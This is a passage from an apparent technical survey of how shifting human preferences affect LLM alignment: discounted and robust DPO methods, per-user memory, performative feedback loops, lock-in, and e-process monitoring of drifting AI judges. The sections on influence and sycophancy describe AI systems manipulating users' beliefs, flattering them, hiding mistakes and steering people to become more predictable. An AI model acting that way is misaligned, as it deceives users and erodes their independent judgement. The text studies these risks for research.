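Son and colleagues tested the method on an artificial problem with 16 possible responses, eight features and 20 comparisons in each of 100 periods. The true preferences stayed constant for 33 periods, changed gradually over the next 33 and then stayed constant again. Non-stationary DPO ranked more than 80% of test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, while ordinary DPO did much worse. The weights moved a distance of about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of 0.94, within the range that worked. A sliding window of the right length was about as accurate in the end but took more training steps, and its results depended more on the choice of length.

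They then fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7b-chat on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 periods. To simulate a sudden shift, they used judgements from one reward model, PairRM, before a change point and from another, ArmoRM, after it. They also varied the share of comparisons on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%. When the change came late and disagreement was high, ordinary DPO mostly learned the old preferences, while non-stationary DPO stayed above 50% accuracy throughout. The difference reached about 20 percentage points in some tests.

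The weights explain this result. If the change comes in period 81, only 20% of the data reflect the new preferences. With γ at 0.95, as in this test, these data get about 65% of the total weight. Where the two reward models always disagree, discounting therefore gives the correct labels most of the weight even though they are a minority of the data.

One test of a gradual shift used survey answers about global issues and moved the preferences step by step from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. It included only answers on which the two countries differed by at least 20 points. Accuracy was above 60% with the discount and around 55% without it. Writing the period into the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend, helped very little. In another gradual test, where the judging criterion moved from helpfulness to safety, the discount raised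 accuracy by more than 10 points. The discount did not lower accuracy when preferences stayed the same.

The results are clear, but the tests favoured the method. In the experiments on helpfulness and safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the change point, so that judgements from just before the change had a weight of about 1% or less. A real developer would have to detect the change first. Accuracy here also means how often the model's implied rewards rank the preferred response first, not how often the model would write it.

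Discounting also assumes that newer judgements are better guides than older ones. This is reasonable when a fact has changed, such as who is president, but less so when people's mood has shifted temporarily. The same γ applies to both cases unless the developer sets it separately for different topics.

### Training for the worst plausible population

A discounted model can respond to a shift only after the new judgements have arrived. Distributionally robust training tries to prepare for the shift. The developer chooses an uncertainty set, which is a collection of populations or datasets that the model might plausibly face, and trains the model to make its worst loss over the whole set as small as possible:

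minimise over policies [ maximum over populations in the set of (average loss) ]

In robust training, an imagined adversary picks the population in the set for which the current model performs worst. Training then improves the model's performance for that population, and the adversary picks again.

Suppose 90% of judges prefer response A to B, and the developer wants to allow for a fall to 70%. Ordinary training fits the 90% figure, so its average loss is 0.33 if nothing changes and 0.76 if support falls. Robust training fits the model as if support were already at 70%, so its average loss is 0.44 if nothing changes and 0.61 if support falls. Robust training therefore reduces the loss after a shift, but it fits the people who actually gave the feedback less well.

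For a single pair of responses, robust training fits the plausible preference probability closest to 50%. If the plausible range includes 50%, the best reward gap is zero, and the policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between the two responses. A robust model therefore learns nothing from feedback on questions where people are almost evenly divided.

### Four robust versions of DPO

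Three papers apply this idea to DPO with different uncertainty sets. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes two methods, Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and KL DPO (KLDPO). *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) proposes DPO-PRO, and *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) addresses three kinds of shift at once.

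| Method | What the adversary may change | How training differs from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| WDPO | Prompts, responses and labels together, by a limited average distance | Penalises a loss that reacts strongly to small changes in the data |
| KLDPO | How often each recorded comparison occurs | Gives more weight to comparisons with a high loss |
| DPO-PRO | Only the share of people who prefer each response | Replaces that share with the least favourable one allowed |
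| TPO | The mix of groups, the prompts and the labels, each within its own limit | Alters prompts, favours badly served groups and penalises large reward gaps |

The Wasserstein distance in WDPO is the smallest average distance that the data points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Finding the exact worst case would take far too much computation for a language model, so Xu and colleagues approximate it by adding a penalty proportional to the typical size of the loss's gradient with respect to the data. The theorem behind this approximation assumes a radius that shrinks as the dataset grows, but a real shift in public opinion does not get smaller when a company collects more labels.

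KLDPO gives each comparison a weight proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ is a temperature. With τ at 0.05, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's counts 7.4 times as much. With τ at 0.005, a value the paper uses for its larger models, it counts nearly 500 million times as much, so the worst-fitted comparisons dominate. Some of these may record the views of a minority that later grows, and others may be mistakes. The adversary in KLDPO can only reweight comparisons already in the data, so the method cannot prepare a model for a preference nobody has yet expressed.

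For linear policies, Xu and colleagues prove that the error of both methods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the amount of training data, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better proof would remove the difference.

Kim and colleagues argue that an adversary with control over prompts and responses can make training too cautious, because it can choose texts that hardly ever occur. In DPO-PRO, the adversary can change only the preference probability. If the data put this probability at q, the adversary can choose any p with

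(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ

The worst case is therefore q plus or minus √(ρq(1 − q)), whichever contradicts the model's current preference. This formula is exact and takes almost no extra computation. It needs an estimate of q for each pair, which can come from several votes, repeated queries to a language model or the scores of a reward model. If there is only one vote per pair, q is 0 or 1, so the allowed range is a single point and the method is the same as DPO.

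The paper does not state this, but the formula implies that when ρ is 0.03, the best reward gap for a contested pair is exactly zero whenever q lies between 41.5% and 58.5%. In the two-group example, where support for response 1 fell from 51.5% to 48.0%, the gap would be zero in both rounds, so the shift would not affect an ideal policy.

TPO allows the adversary to reverse up to a fraction ρ of the labels on each pair. Jian and Yang show that this adds ρ times the reward gap to the loss whenever the gap favours the chosen response. For a pair with one recorded choice, ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap indefinitely. With the penalty, the loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.9 when ρ is 0.05 and 4.6 when ρ is 0.01. The model then behaves as if at least 5% or 1% of people, respectively, preferred the other response.

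Each training step of TPO has three parts:

1. It alters the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss, within a limit.
2. It increases the weight of groups with a high loss, within another limit.
3. It updates the policy on the altered prompts with the new group weights.

### How much the robust methods help

Xu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model, on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated them with judges that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the judges resembled those in training but deteriorated as the judges shifted towards anger, whereas WDPO and KLDPO held steady.

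Their results with larger models are harder to interpret. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 62% on a test of following instructions when trained with ordinary DPO, and as much as 75% with KLDPO. On a mathematics test, KLDPO raised the score from 3% to as much as 24%, but on a test of multi-step reasoning the score fell from 44% to between 34% and 36%. These benchmarks measure ability more than agreement with anyone's preferences. The DPO baseline was also weak. When Jian and Yang trained the same model with ordinary DPO on similar data, it scored 75% on following instructions and 20% on mathematics, so much of KLDPO's apparent gain may come from a poor DPO run.

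Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO by reversing preferences at random while training the small model Phi-3-mini. The table shows how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer higher than the answer chosen in the dataset.

| Method | No reversals | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| DrDPO (an earlier robust method) | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
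| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper reports that DPO-PRO did best at every noise level, but at 30% noise both other methods did better. With a ρ of 0.1, DPO-PRO's results varied least, but it scored lower when the labels were right. At 60% noise, most labels are wrong, so a method can only do less damage by learning less from them.

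In a second test, Llama 3 wrote rules for deciding which women in a maternal health programme should receive a phone call. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35% of comparisons and DPO won 55%. With 30% of preferences reversed, DPO-PRO won 64% and DPO won 45%. Oddly, DPO-PRO did much better with worse labels, which may mean that single runs vary a lot.

Jian and Yang tested TPO on more kinds of shift. They changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the reward that defined the preferences, and then did all three together. With the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO's accuracy under the combined shift was 85.3%, compared with 84.2% for WDPO and 82.6% for DPO. In the worst-served group, TPO's accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 78.8% for WDPO and 76.4% for DPO.

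They also ran each part of TPO alone. When only the preferences shifted, the part that allows for reversed labels scored 83.3%, barely above DPO's 82.9%. The part that alters prompts scored 85.0%, close to the full method's 85.4%. Unexpectedly, most of the gain against preference drift came from a part meant for something else, perhaps because altering prompts reduces overfitting in general. WDPO's advantage was not consistent either. With Llama-3.2-1B, it scored 85.3% when the preferences shifted, below DPO's 86.9%.

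### Why robust training does not cap the change

Robust training limits a model's loss if people's preferences change within the uncertainty set, but it does not keep successive versions of the model similar. When the developer retrains on new feedback, the set moves with the data, and training prepares the new model for populations around the new centre.

DPO-PRO shows that this gives little protection outside the contested range. With ρ at 0.03, a rise in support for a response from 60% to 70% increases the reward gap by 0.43, almost as much as the 0.44 in ordinary DPO. If support falls from 70% to 30%, the gap goes from +0.49 to −0.49. With a neutral reference policy and β at 0.1, the model goes from giving that response 99% of the time to less than 1%. To rule out such a reversal, a developer still needs to limit the update itself.

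Discounting and robust training can work together. If preferences never move by more than one point a month, a discounted estimate with γ at 0.9 lags by at most 9 points, and its sampling error will usually be under 1 point. An uncertainty set with a 10-point radius around that estimate will then usually include the current population. This gives the developer a reason to choose that radius, though it again requires a limit on how fast preferences change.

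### Keeping preferences with each user

Both approaches still produce one policy for everyone. An assistant can instead keep notes on what each person wants and consult them when that person returns, without changing the weights of the shared model. In the two-group example, each user would get answers that suit their own group, and those answers would stay the same if group A's share of the users fell from 45% to 40%.

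This design also has a simple sensitivity bound. If a tenth of users change their preferences, and each person's notes affect only the assistant's behaviour towards that person, the system's average behaviour across equally active users changes by at most 10 percentage points. L is therefore 1, without assuming linear rewards or perfect training. However, the assistant's behaviour may change completely for the users whose preferences changed.

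In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built such a system at Meta. Their agent stores short notes for each user, such as a favourite drink. When a request is ambiguous, it looks for a relevant note and asks a question if it finds none. If it receives a correction after acting, it rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

The researchers tested the agent on household tasks with 40 simulated users and on online shopping with 20. After the agent had learned each user's preferences, they replaced those preferences with new ones, let it learn again and measured how often it chose correctly without further help.

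| Agent | Household, original preferences | Household, new preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, new preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before acting only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after acting only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household tasks, the agent that could only ask questions did worse after the change than an agent with no memory, because once it had a confident note, it saw no ambiguity and stopped asking. Liang and colleagues prove that when preferences can switch without warning, the number of mistakes made by an agent that never receives corrections can grow in proportion to time, while an agent that fixes its notes after the first error makes about one mistake per switch. The proof assumes that one correction reveals everything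 that has changed. Real corrections seem to achieve less, judging by the 68.8% in the table.

Leaving the shared model fixed lowers quality. *COPE* (Cao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives each user a short list of learned numbers that the model reads before the user's request, but it also trains the shared model on everyone's feedback. With 256 simulated users who gave feedback a quarter of the time, the untrained model scored 2.4 out of 10 for personal fit and completeness combined. Adding a written profile of the user to the prompt, which needs no training, raised the score to 3.6, and COPE raised it to 4.6. With COPE, however, one person's feedback can alter the model that answers another. A KL penalty discourages large changes from the original model, which stays the reference throughout.

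Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model's weights directly on what users write next. Their method shows the model a user's follow-up message, recalculates how likely each word of its earlier answer would have been given that message, and trains the model towards the new probabilities. If a user complains that the answer should have been only "yes" or "no", the extra words become less likely. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on a standard test of answer quality from 49.3% to 51.9%. The same method can adapt a model to one person, but preventing that person's feedback from affecting others would require separate weights for each user.

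Per-user notes may also entrench people's views. The simulated users in Liang and colleagues' tests noticed when they got the wrong drink and said so. If an assistant notes someone's political leaning and gives answers that fit it, that person has no such error to point out, so the note stays and they see fewer reasons to reconsider. In simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, pairs of users and assistants recovered more slowly from a change when the assistants pulled users more strongly towards their past values. Experiments on drinks and shopping cannot show how large this effect would be for opinions.

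A developer can reduce the risk by limiting the notes to things like tone, format and practical tastes, and leaving facts and safety rules to the shared model. The developer could also give older notes less weight, as with discounted judgements, so that the assistant eventually asks the user again. Neither measure protects third parties from a user who consistently wants to harm them and whose notes accurately record this, so some behaviour has to stay the same for all users.

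## When the model influences the preferences it is trained on

An assistant can change the views of the people who later judge its successor. A developer who treats preference drift as independent of the assistant will therefore underestimate the total change, because each change in behaviour causes a further change in preferences.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, the original prediction looks correct.

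### A feedback loop with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses and the reference policy is neutral and fixed. Near an even split, the ideal policy moves about 1/β points for each point of change in people's preferences, in line with the KL bound. Suppose also that preferences move s points for each point of change in the model's behaviour, perhaps because people get used to an answer they see often.

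Any disturbance then comes back at the next retraining multiplied by s/β. With β at 0.5 and s at 0.1, this factor is 0.2. If an outside event permanently raises support for response 1 by one point, the next release gives that response 2 points more often than before. Later releases give it 2.4 and then 2.48 points more often, approaching 2.5. The loop multiplies the final change by

1 / (1 − s/β)

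which is 1.25 here. If the outside event is temporary, its effect shrinks to a fifth at each update and soon disappears.

With β at 0.05, the factor is 2 and disturbances grow. Suppose a temporary event raises support for response 1 to 51% in a single round. The next release gives that response 69% of the time. The event's direct effect has ended by then, but exposure to the new release brings support to 51.9%, so the release after that gives the response 82% of the time. Eventually the model levels off at giving response 1 about 98% of the time, although only 55% of people prefer it. If support had briefly fallen to 49% instead, the model would have ended up giving response 2 98% of the time.

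Resetting the reference makes the feedback loop worse. Near an even split, each update multiplies a disturbance by 1 + s/β. This factor is above 1 for any positive s, so raising β slows the growth but can't stop it. With β at 0.5 and s at 0.1, a disturbance doubles in about four updates.

If people tire of an answer they see often, s is negative and the loop reduces the change. But if s/β is below −1, each release overshoots in the opposite direction from the last.

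A short calculation extends the sensitivity bound to such loops. Suppose training has a sensitivity of L and people have a sensitivity of at most s, both measured by total variation distance. If L × s is below 1, an outside shift of size d changes the policy that retraining eventually reaches by at most

L × d / (1 − L × s)

With β at 0.5, L is 2 in this example, so the limit is 2.5 points per point of outside change. A developer who considered only the training step would expect at most 2 points.

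### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar condition for prediction models in general. Retraining converges to a single model if

sensitivity × smoothness < curvature

Sensitivity is the most the data can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model's parameters. Smoothness limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Curvature is the least the loss curves upwards in any direction.

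When the model's parameters change, its training data shifts by at most the sensitivity times that change. As in the proof for linear reward models, the minimum of the training loss then moves by at most the smoothness times the shift in the data, divided by the curvature. If the minimum moves less than the parameters did, each retraining brings the model closer to a performatively stable model, which is one that retraining on its own data would leave unchanged.

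Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. In one of their examples, people do the opposite of what the model predicts, so the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the penalty on large weights adds λ to it, so regularising the reward model also helps stabilise the loop.

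A stable model is not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces are always consistent with it. In the loop with β at 0.05, the model is stable when it gives response 1 either 98% or 2% of the time, and which of these the company ends up with depends on a temporary chance event.

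Choosing the model with the lowest error on the data it produces does not solve the problem either. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose the chance of heads is 60% when the forecast is 50%, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 62.5% is stable because the chance of heads is then also 62.5%. A forecast of 66.7% has a slightly lower average squared error, 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, even though the chance of heads is then only 63.3%. The exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

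A model can reduce its error by changing the people whose behaviour it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. An assistant that minimised its error on the preferences it produced would gain from making people more uniform. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and lowest-error models are close to each other when the model only weakly affects the data, so the distinction matters most when the model's influence is strong.

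### What happens when the influence is strong

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, remove the condition on people's sensitivity by allowing a mixture of models. They use no-regret algorithms, which update a model round by round so that its average loss approaches that of the best single model chosen with hindsight. They prove that if a company trains with such an algorithm and serves each user a version picked at random from all those produced, then on average no single replacement model would have fitted the resulting data much better. The possible improvement is at most the total regret divided by the number of rounds.

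This guarantee holds no matter how people respond to the model. In the example where people do the opposite of the prediction, retraining on the whole history brings the model's prediction close to one half instead of alternating between extremes. It also covers the logistic loss used to fit Bradley-Terry models, even without regularisation. No equally general guarantee is possible for a single model, because a stable model may not exist, and even when one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

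The mixture would be awkward for an AI assistant because it gives old versions as much weight as new ones, so some users would get outdated answers. A company that retrains every three months also produces only 20 versions in five years, and the guarantee is weak after so few rounds. This kind of stability also doesn't limit how much successive versions can differ.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what retraining converges to. In his basic model, each outcome is the sum of a stable signal, such as the quality of a video, and b times the model's prediction. Retraining with squared error and a penalty of strength δ on large predictions gives

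new prediction = (stable signal + b × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

If b is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to the stable signal divided by 1 + δ − b. A large enough penalty therefore makes the predictions converge however strong the feedback is. The final predictions rank items in the same order as the stable signal, although their absolute size is wrong. In Hardt's example, even if a click depends 90% on how prominently a site displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, the predictions eventually converge to quality under repeated retraining.

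The ranking can be wrong when feedback is stronger for some items than for others, a case Hardt also analyses. Suppose response 1 has a stable signal of 1.0 and b = 0.5, while response 2 has a stable signal of 1.2 and b = 0.2. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 2.0 and 1.5, so the worse response ranks first. A penalty δ above 1 restores the right order. Feedback on opinions may well be uneven, because some answers are more persuasive than others.

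Hardt also shows how to measure the feedback from three successive models. In the two-response loop, the releases were 2, 2.4 and 2.48 points from the starting point, so the steps between them are 0.4 and 0.08. The ratio of the second step to the first is 0.2, which equals s/β, so a developer who knows β can work out s. The method assumes that nothing else changes, and Hardt shows that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the stable signal or b varies over time. At least one of them usually will when preferences drift from several sources.

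Fresh human data can serve as the stable signal when a language model trains partly on its own output. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the initial error shrinks by a tenth per round, and about 12% of it remains after 20 rounds. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that fresh data cannot make people's behaviour independent of the models they already use, even if the training set contains no synthetic text. In Hardt's terms, the stable signal may itself contain feedback.

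### When the model supplies the responses that people compare

A model can also influence its own training without changing anyone's mind, because developers often ask people to compare responses from the current release. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO. IPO scores a response by how often people prefer it to the other responses in the sample, so the score depends on what those responses are. The ideal policy has the same form as in RLHF, with this win rate in place of the reward.

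Suppose 60% of people prefer response 1 to 2, 60% prefer 2 to 3, and 60% prefer 3 to 1. Such cycles can arise when groups with different priorities contribute to the same feedback. If the model mostly gives response 2, response 1 wins most comparisons and the next release favours it. Response 3 then beats response 1, and once a release favours response 3, response 2 beats it.

Whether the cycle dies out depends on the training settings. Chen and colleagues' formulas imply that, with a fixed uniform reference and all comparison responses drawn from the current model, the releases keep cycling if β is below about 0.058 and settle if β is above about 0.087. If half of the comparison responses come from a fixed source instead, both figures are halved. If the reference resets completely to the latest release, the cycle persists at any β.

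When people agree on a clear order, the problem is instead that a model with a fully resetting reference eventually gives only the top response. Keeping part of the reference fixed preserves some variety, but less when β is low or when more of the comparison responses come from the model itself.

Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on several qualities. Repeating the update 3,000 times produced both cycling and collapse, and both were stronger at more aggressive settings. But the researchers built each set of preferences by choosing a quality at random for each pair of responses, which can by itself create cycles in the preferences. They also iterated the formula instead of training language models. The experiment supports the mathematics but doesn't show how often real feedback contains cycles.

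### Why training can reward influence

So far the model has influenced people only as a side effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines when training would reward a model for influencing people. It extends the Markov decision process, the usual framework for reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a reward for each move. The paper's dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change this state, and the person's reward for a given action depends on it.

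In their main example, an AI system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. The first exposure gives Bob a reward of −100 but makes him a believer, and each later exposure gives +100. The total is +100 after three steps and keeps rising, so a system that maximises the sum of these rewards over three or more steps will convert him. The original Bob never wants to be shown this material, while the converted Bob always does. No policy is best for both, so the developer has to choose whose evaluation counts.

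Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible choices.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the AI | Gives up on improving on that development |
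| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Overlooks delayed harm and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Someone must choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | May permit only inaction |

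They consider standard RLHF most similar to final reward, because people judge a response after reading it. If the response has flattered them or hidden a mistake, their judgement already reflects that. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a condition for one such effect. To a first approximation, training makes a model agree with users' stated beliefs more often if answers that agree have a higher average reward than those that don't. For example, if half of the reference policy's answers agree and their reward is 0.2 higher, the formula for the ideal policy gives a rise in agreement of about 5 points when β is 1. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that prevents agreement from increasing, which is a penalty on agreement. Of the policies that don't increase agreement, the resulting one is the closest, in KL divergence,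 to what training would otherwise have produced.

Using initial reward removes the direct incentive to change people's evaluations, but it can also prevent those evaluations from changing on their own. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the developer learns his preferences, the best policy under initial reward keeps him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have reconsidered. Carroll and colleagues point out that regular retraining may not help, because someone whose preferences are locked in will express the same preferences again.

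Planning over a shorter period has mixed effects. A system that looks only one step ahead can't discover forms of persuasion that take many steps, and it has less time to benefit from them. But it also misses delayed harms. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but damages trust later, so a recommender that plans over a short period may choose it when one that plans further ahead would not.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. It accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as inaction, then rules it out if another acceptable policy is better for some version and worse for none. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. *Constructive Alignment* concludes from this result that a useful objective needs some standard for judging changes in preferences. The mathematics of the decision process can't supply that standard because, as Carroll and colleagues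 show, the same structure can describe influence that most people would welcome. Their deliberately simple examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often deployed systems influence people in these ways.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Influence on individuals could add up to a loss of diversity across a population. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to correct.

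Their theorem concerns a group of users and one AI system trying to estimate an unknown number. Each agent makes a new, noisy measurement in every round. The AI combines the users' beliefs with its own, and the users then combine the AI's belief with theirs. Neither side allows for the fact that the other's belief already contains its own, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes confident in a false estimate if

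number of users × AI's trust in each user × users' trust in the AI > 1

Trust of 0.1 means treating the other's belief as a tenth as precise as it is supposed to be. Each trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by the product on the left. If the product is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only steadily, so early errors swamp later measurements. If it is 1 or less, the estimates converge to the truth. (The paper states the theorem for private estimates, which converge in any case, but its argument and simulations concern the combined beliefs.)

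With 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 on both sides is enough for lock-in. With a million, the threshold would be 0.001, though Qiu and colleagues note that people give each individual's view less weight as a group grows. Their model leaves out conversations between users and outside fact-checking. It applies to questions with a true answer, so its conclusion does not carry over directly to values, which may have no correct answer.

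A user's trust in the assistant may rise as the loop continues. Tomašev and colleagues describe a "trust trap", in which a user trusts and uses an assistant more because it fits them closely. The assistant then gains more influence, which holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. If the assistant also flatters the user, it hides the mismatch that might have prompted a correction.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. The small model GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with differing views on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported back to them. Over 200 rounds, opinions on every topic converged near one end of the scale. The result held across eight runs. However, the same model played every role, and the researchers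 told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, so the convergence may partly reflect the model's own leanings and its tendency to follow instructions.

For evidence from real use, they analysed 837,989 WildChat conversations collected over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, mainly concepts related to morality, politics or religion. This diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. They also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the site switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could study. A separate analysis of the most active users found a negative effect on all six measures of diversity, but only two effects were statistically significant.

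These findings are weak evidence for lock-in. The range of concepts in people's messages may have narrowed because they used the chatbot for different tasks, without changing their beliefs. A new version also differs from the old one in many ways besides learning from more recent users, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why diversity dropped. They suggest that AI companies run randomised experiments on their own chatbots. For example, a company could randomly assign users to an old or a new version and later compare their judgements of the same responses, which would also give a direct estimate of s.

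## Detecting drift in people, in the measurement and in the model

A randomised experiment compares two versions of a model at the same time. A difference between this quarter's scores and last quarter's is harder to interpret, because the people, the measurement and the model may all have changed in between.

Suppose users rated 80% of an assistant's answers favourably in spring and only 74% in autumn. The raters or their standards may have changed, the company may have redesigned its rating form, or the assistant may have got worse. Retraining would make sense if the assistant got worse, but if the new form caused the drop, retraining would only adapt the assistant to the form.

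To tell these causes apart, the company needs to have kept the assistant's spring answers to a fixed set of prompts, the old rating form and a panel of people willing to rate again. In autumn it can then change one thing at a time, as in this invented case:

| Panel's rating | Form | Answers | Favourable | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Old | Old | 80% | – | – |
| Autumn | Old | Old | 78% | −2 | People |
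| Autumn | New | Old | 75% | −3 | Form |
| Autumn | New | New | 74% | −1 | Model |

Half of the fall comes from the form. A different, randomly chosen part of the panel should do each of the three autumn ratings, because people who have just rated an answer on one form tend to repeat that rating on another. The split can also depend on the order of the steps, for example if the new form penalises the new model's style. In that case, the company has to test more combinations.

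Asking the same people again measures change more precisely than asking a new sample. If 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question twice and 15% of them change their answer, in roughly equal numbers each way, the standard error of the change is √(0.15/1000), or 1.2 percentage points, compared with up to 2.2 for two separate samples of that size. Some of the 15% will have answered inconsistently without changing their preference, and the company can estimate how many by repeating a few questions within days.

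Panels also lose members, and some groups leave faster than others. Fixed demographic weights correct for this, as in the example with groups A and B. If the company also calculates the result with the current users' weights, the difference between the two figures shows how much of the change comes from changes in who uses the assistant. Weights don't correct the result if the people who stay think differently from those in the same group who leave. The company can check for this by recruiting some new members each round and comparing them with the old ones.

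### An anchor set for the judge

Many companies use an AI model as a judge to score their assistant's answers continuously, and the judge's provider may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking the judge with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people rated before monitoring began. The current judge scores a randomly chosen answer from this set at regular intervals. The answers and the human ratings never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings must come from the judge.

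The remaining difficulty is deciding when the gap has changed. When nothing has changed, a single significance test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20, but a company that tests fresh data every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. Many dashboards test the most recent results each time a new result arrives. Successive tests then share most of their data, so each adds less risk of a false alarm, but the dashboard runs far more tests.

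An e-process avoids this problem. It is a running total that works like the money of a gambler who bets that something has changed:

1. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new result, it chooses a stake λ, using only earlier results and keeping λ small enough that the wealth can't become negative.
3. The judge scores a random anchor. The monitor subtracts the human rating from that score and rescales the difference to a number g between 0 and 1.
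4. The monitor multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(q − g), where q is the average of g for the original judge.
5. It raises an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the average multiplier is 1 whatever the stake, which makes the bet fair. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore check the total after every result, for as long as it likes, with at most a 5% chance of ever getting a false alarm.

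If the judge becomes harsher, g is usually below q and the wealth grows exponentially. With q at 0.5, a stake of 1 and every g at 0.4, each anchor multiplies the wealth by 1.1, so it passes 20 after 32 anchors. A second process with the sign reversed detects a more lenient judge. Running several processes at once requires a higher threshold. For five quality ratings, two directions and a total false-alarm probability of 10%, Li used a threshold of 100, which the wealth in this example would pass after 49 anchors.

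### Which alarms to trust

Li tested the method on assistants' answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries from TL;DR, both of which have human ratings. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and the judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. The judge changed at item 300. In one test, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which turned out to be more lenient. In another, Li kept the same model but prompted it to score more strictly.

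The table compares three ways of monitoring the same anchor scores, with 60 streams in each condition. The first figure is for HelpSteer2 and the second for TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms without drift | Lenient judge detected | Strict judge detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test at the 5% level | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

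After each new anchor, the rolling z-test compares the latest results with the starting average. It appears to miss the change only in streams where it had already raised an alarm before the judge changed. Page–Hinkley, a classical method, adds up deviations from the starting average. It needed 60 extra streams without drift to set its threshold, and on HelpSteer2 it almost never detected the lenient judge.

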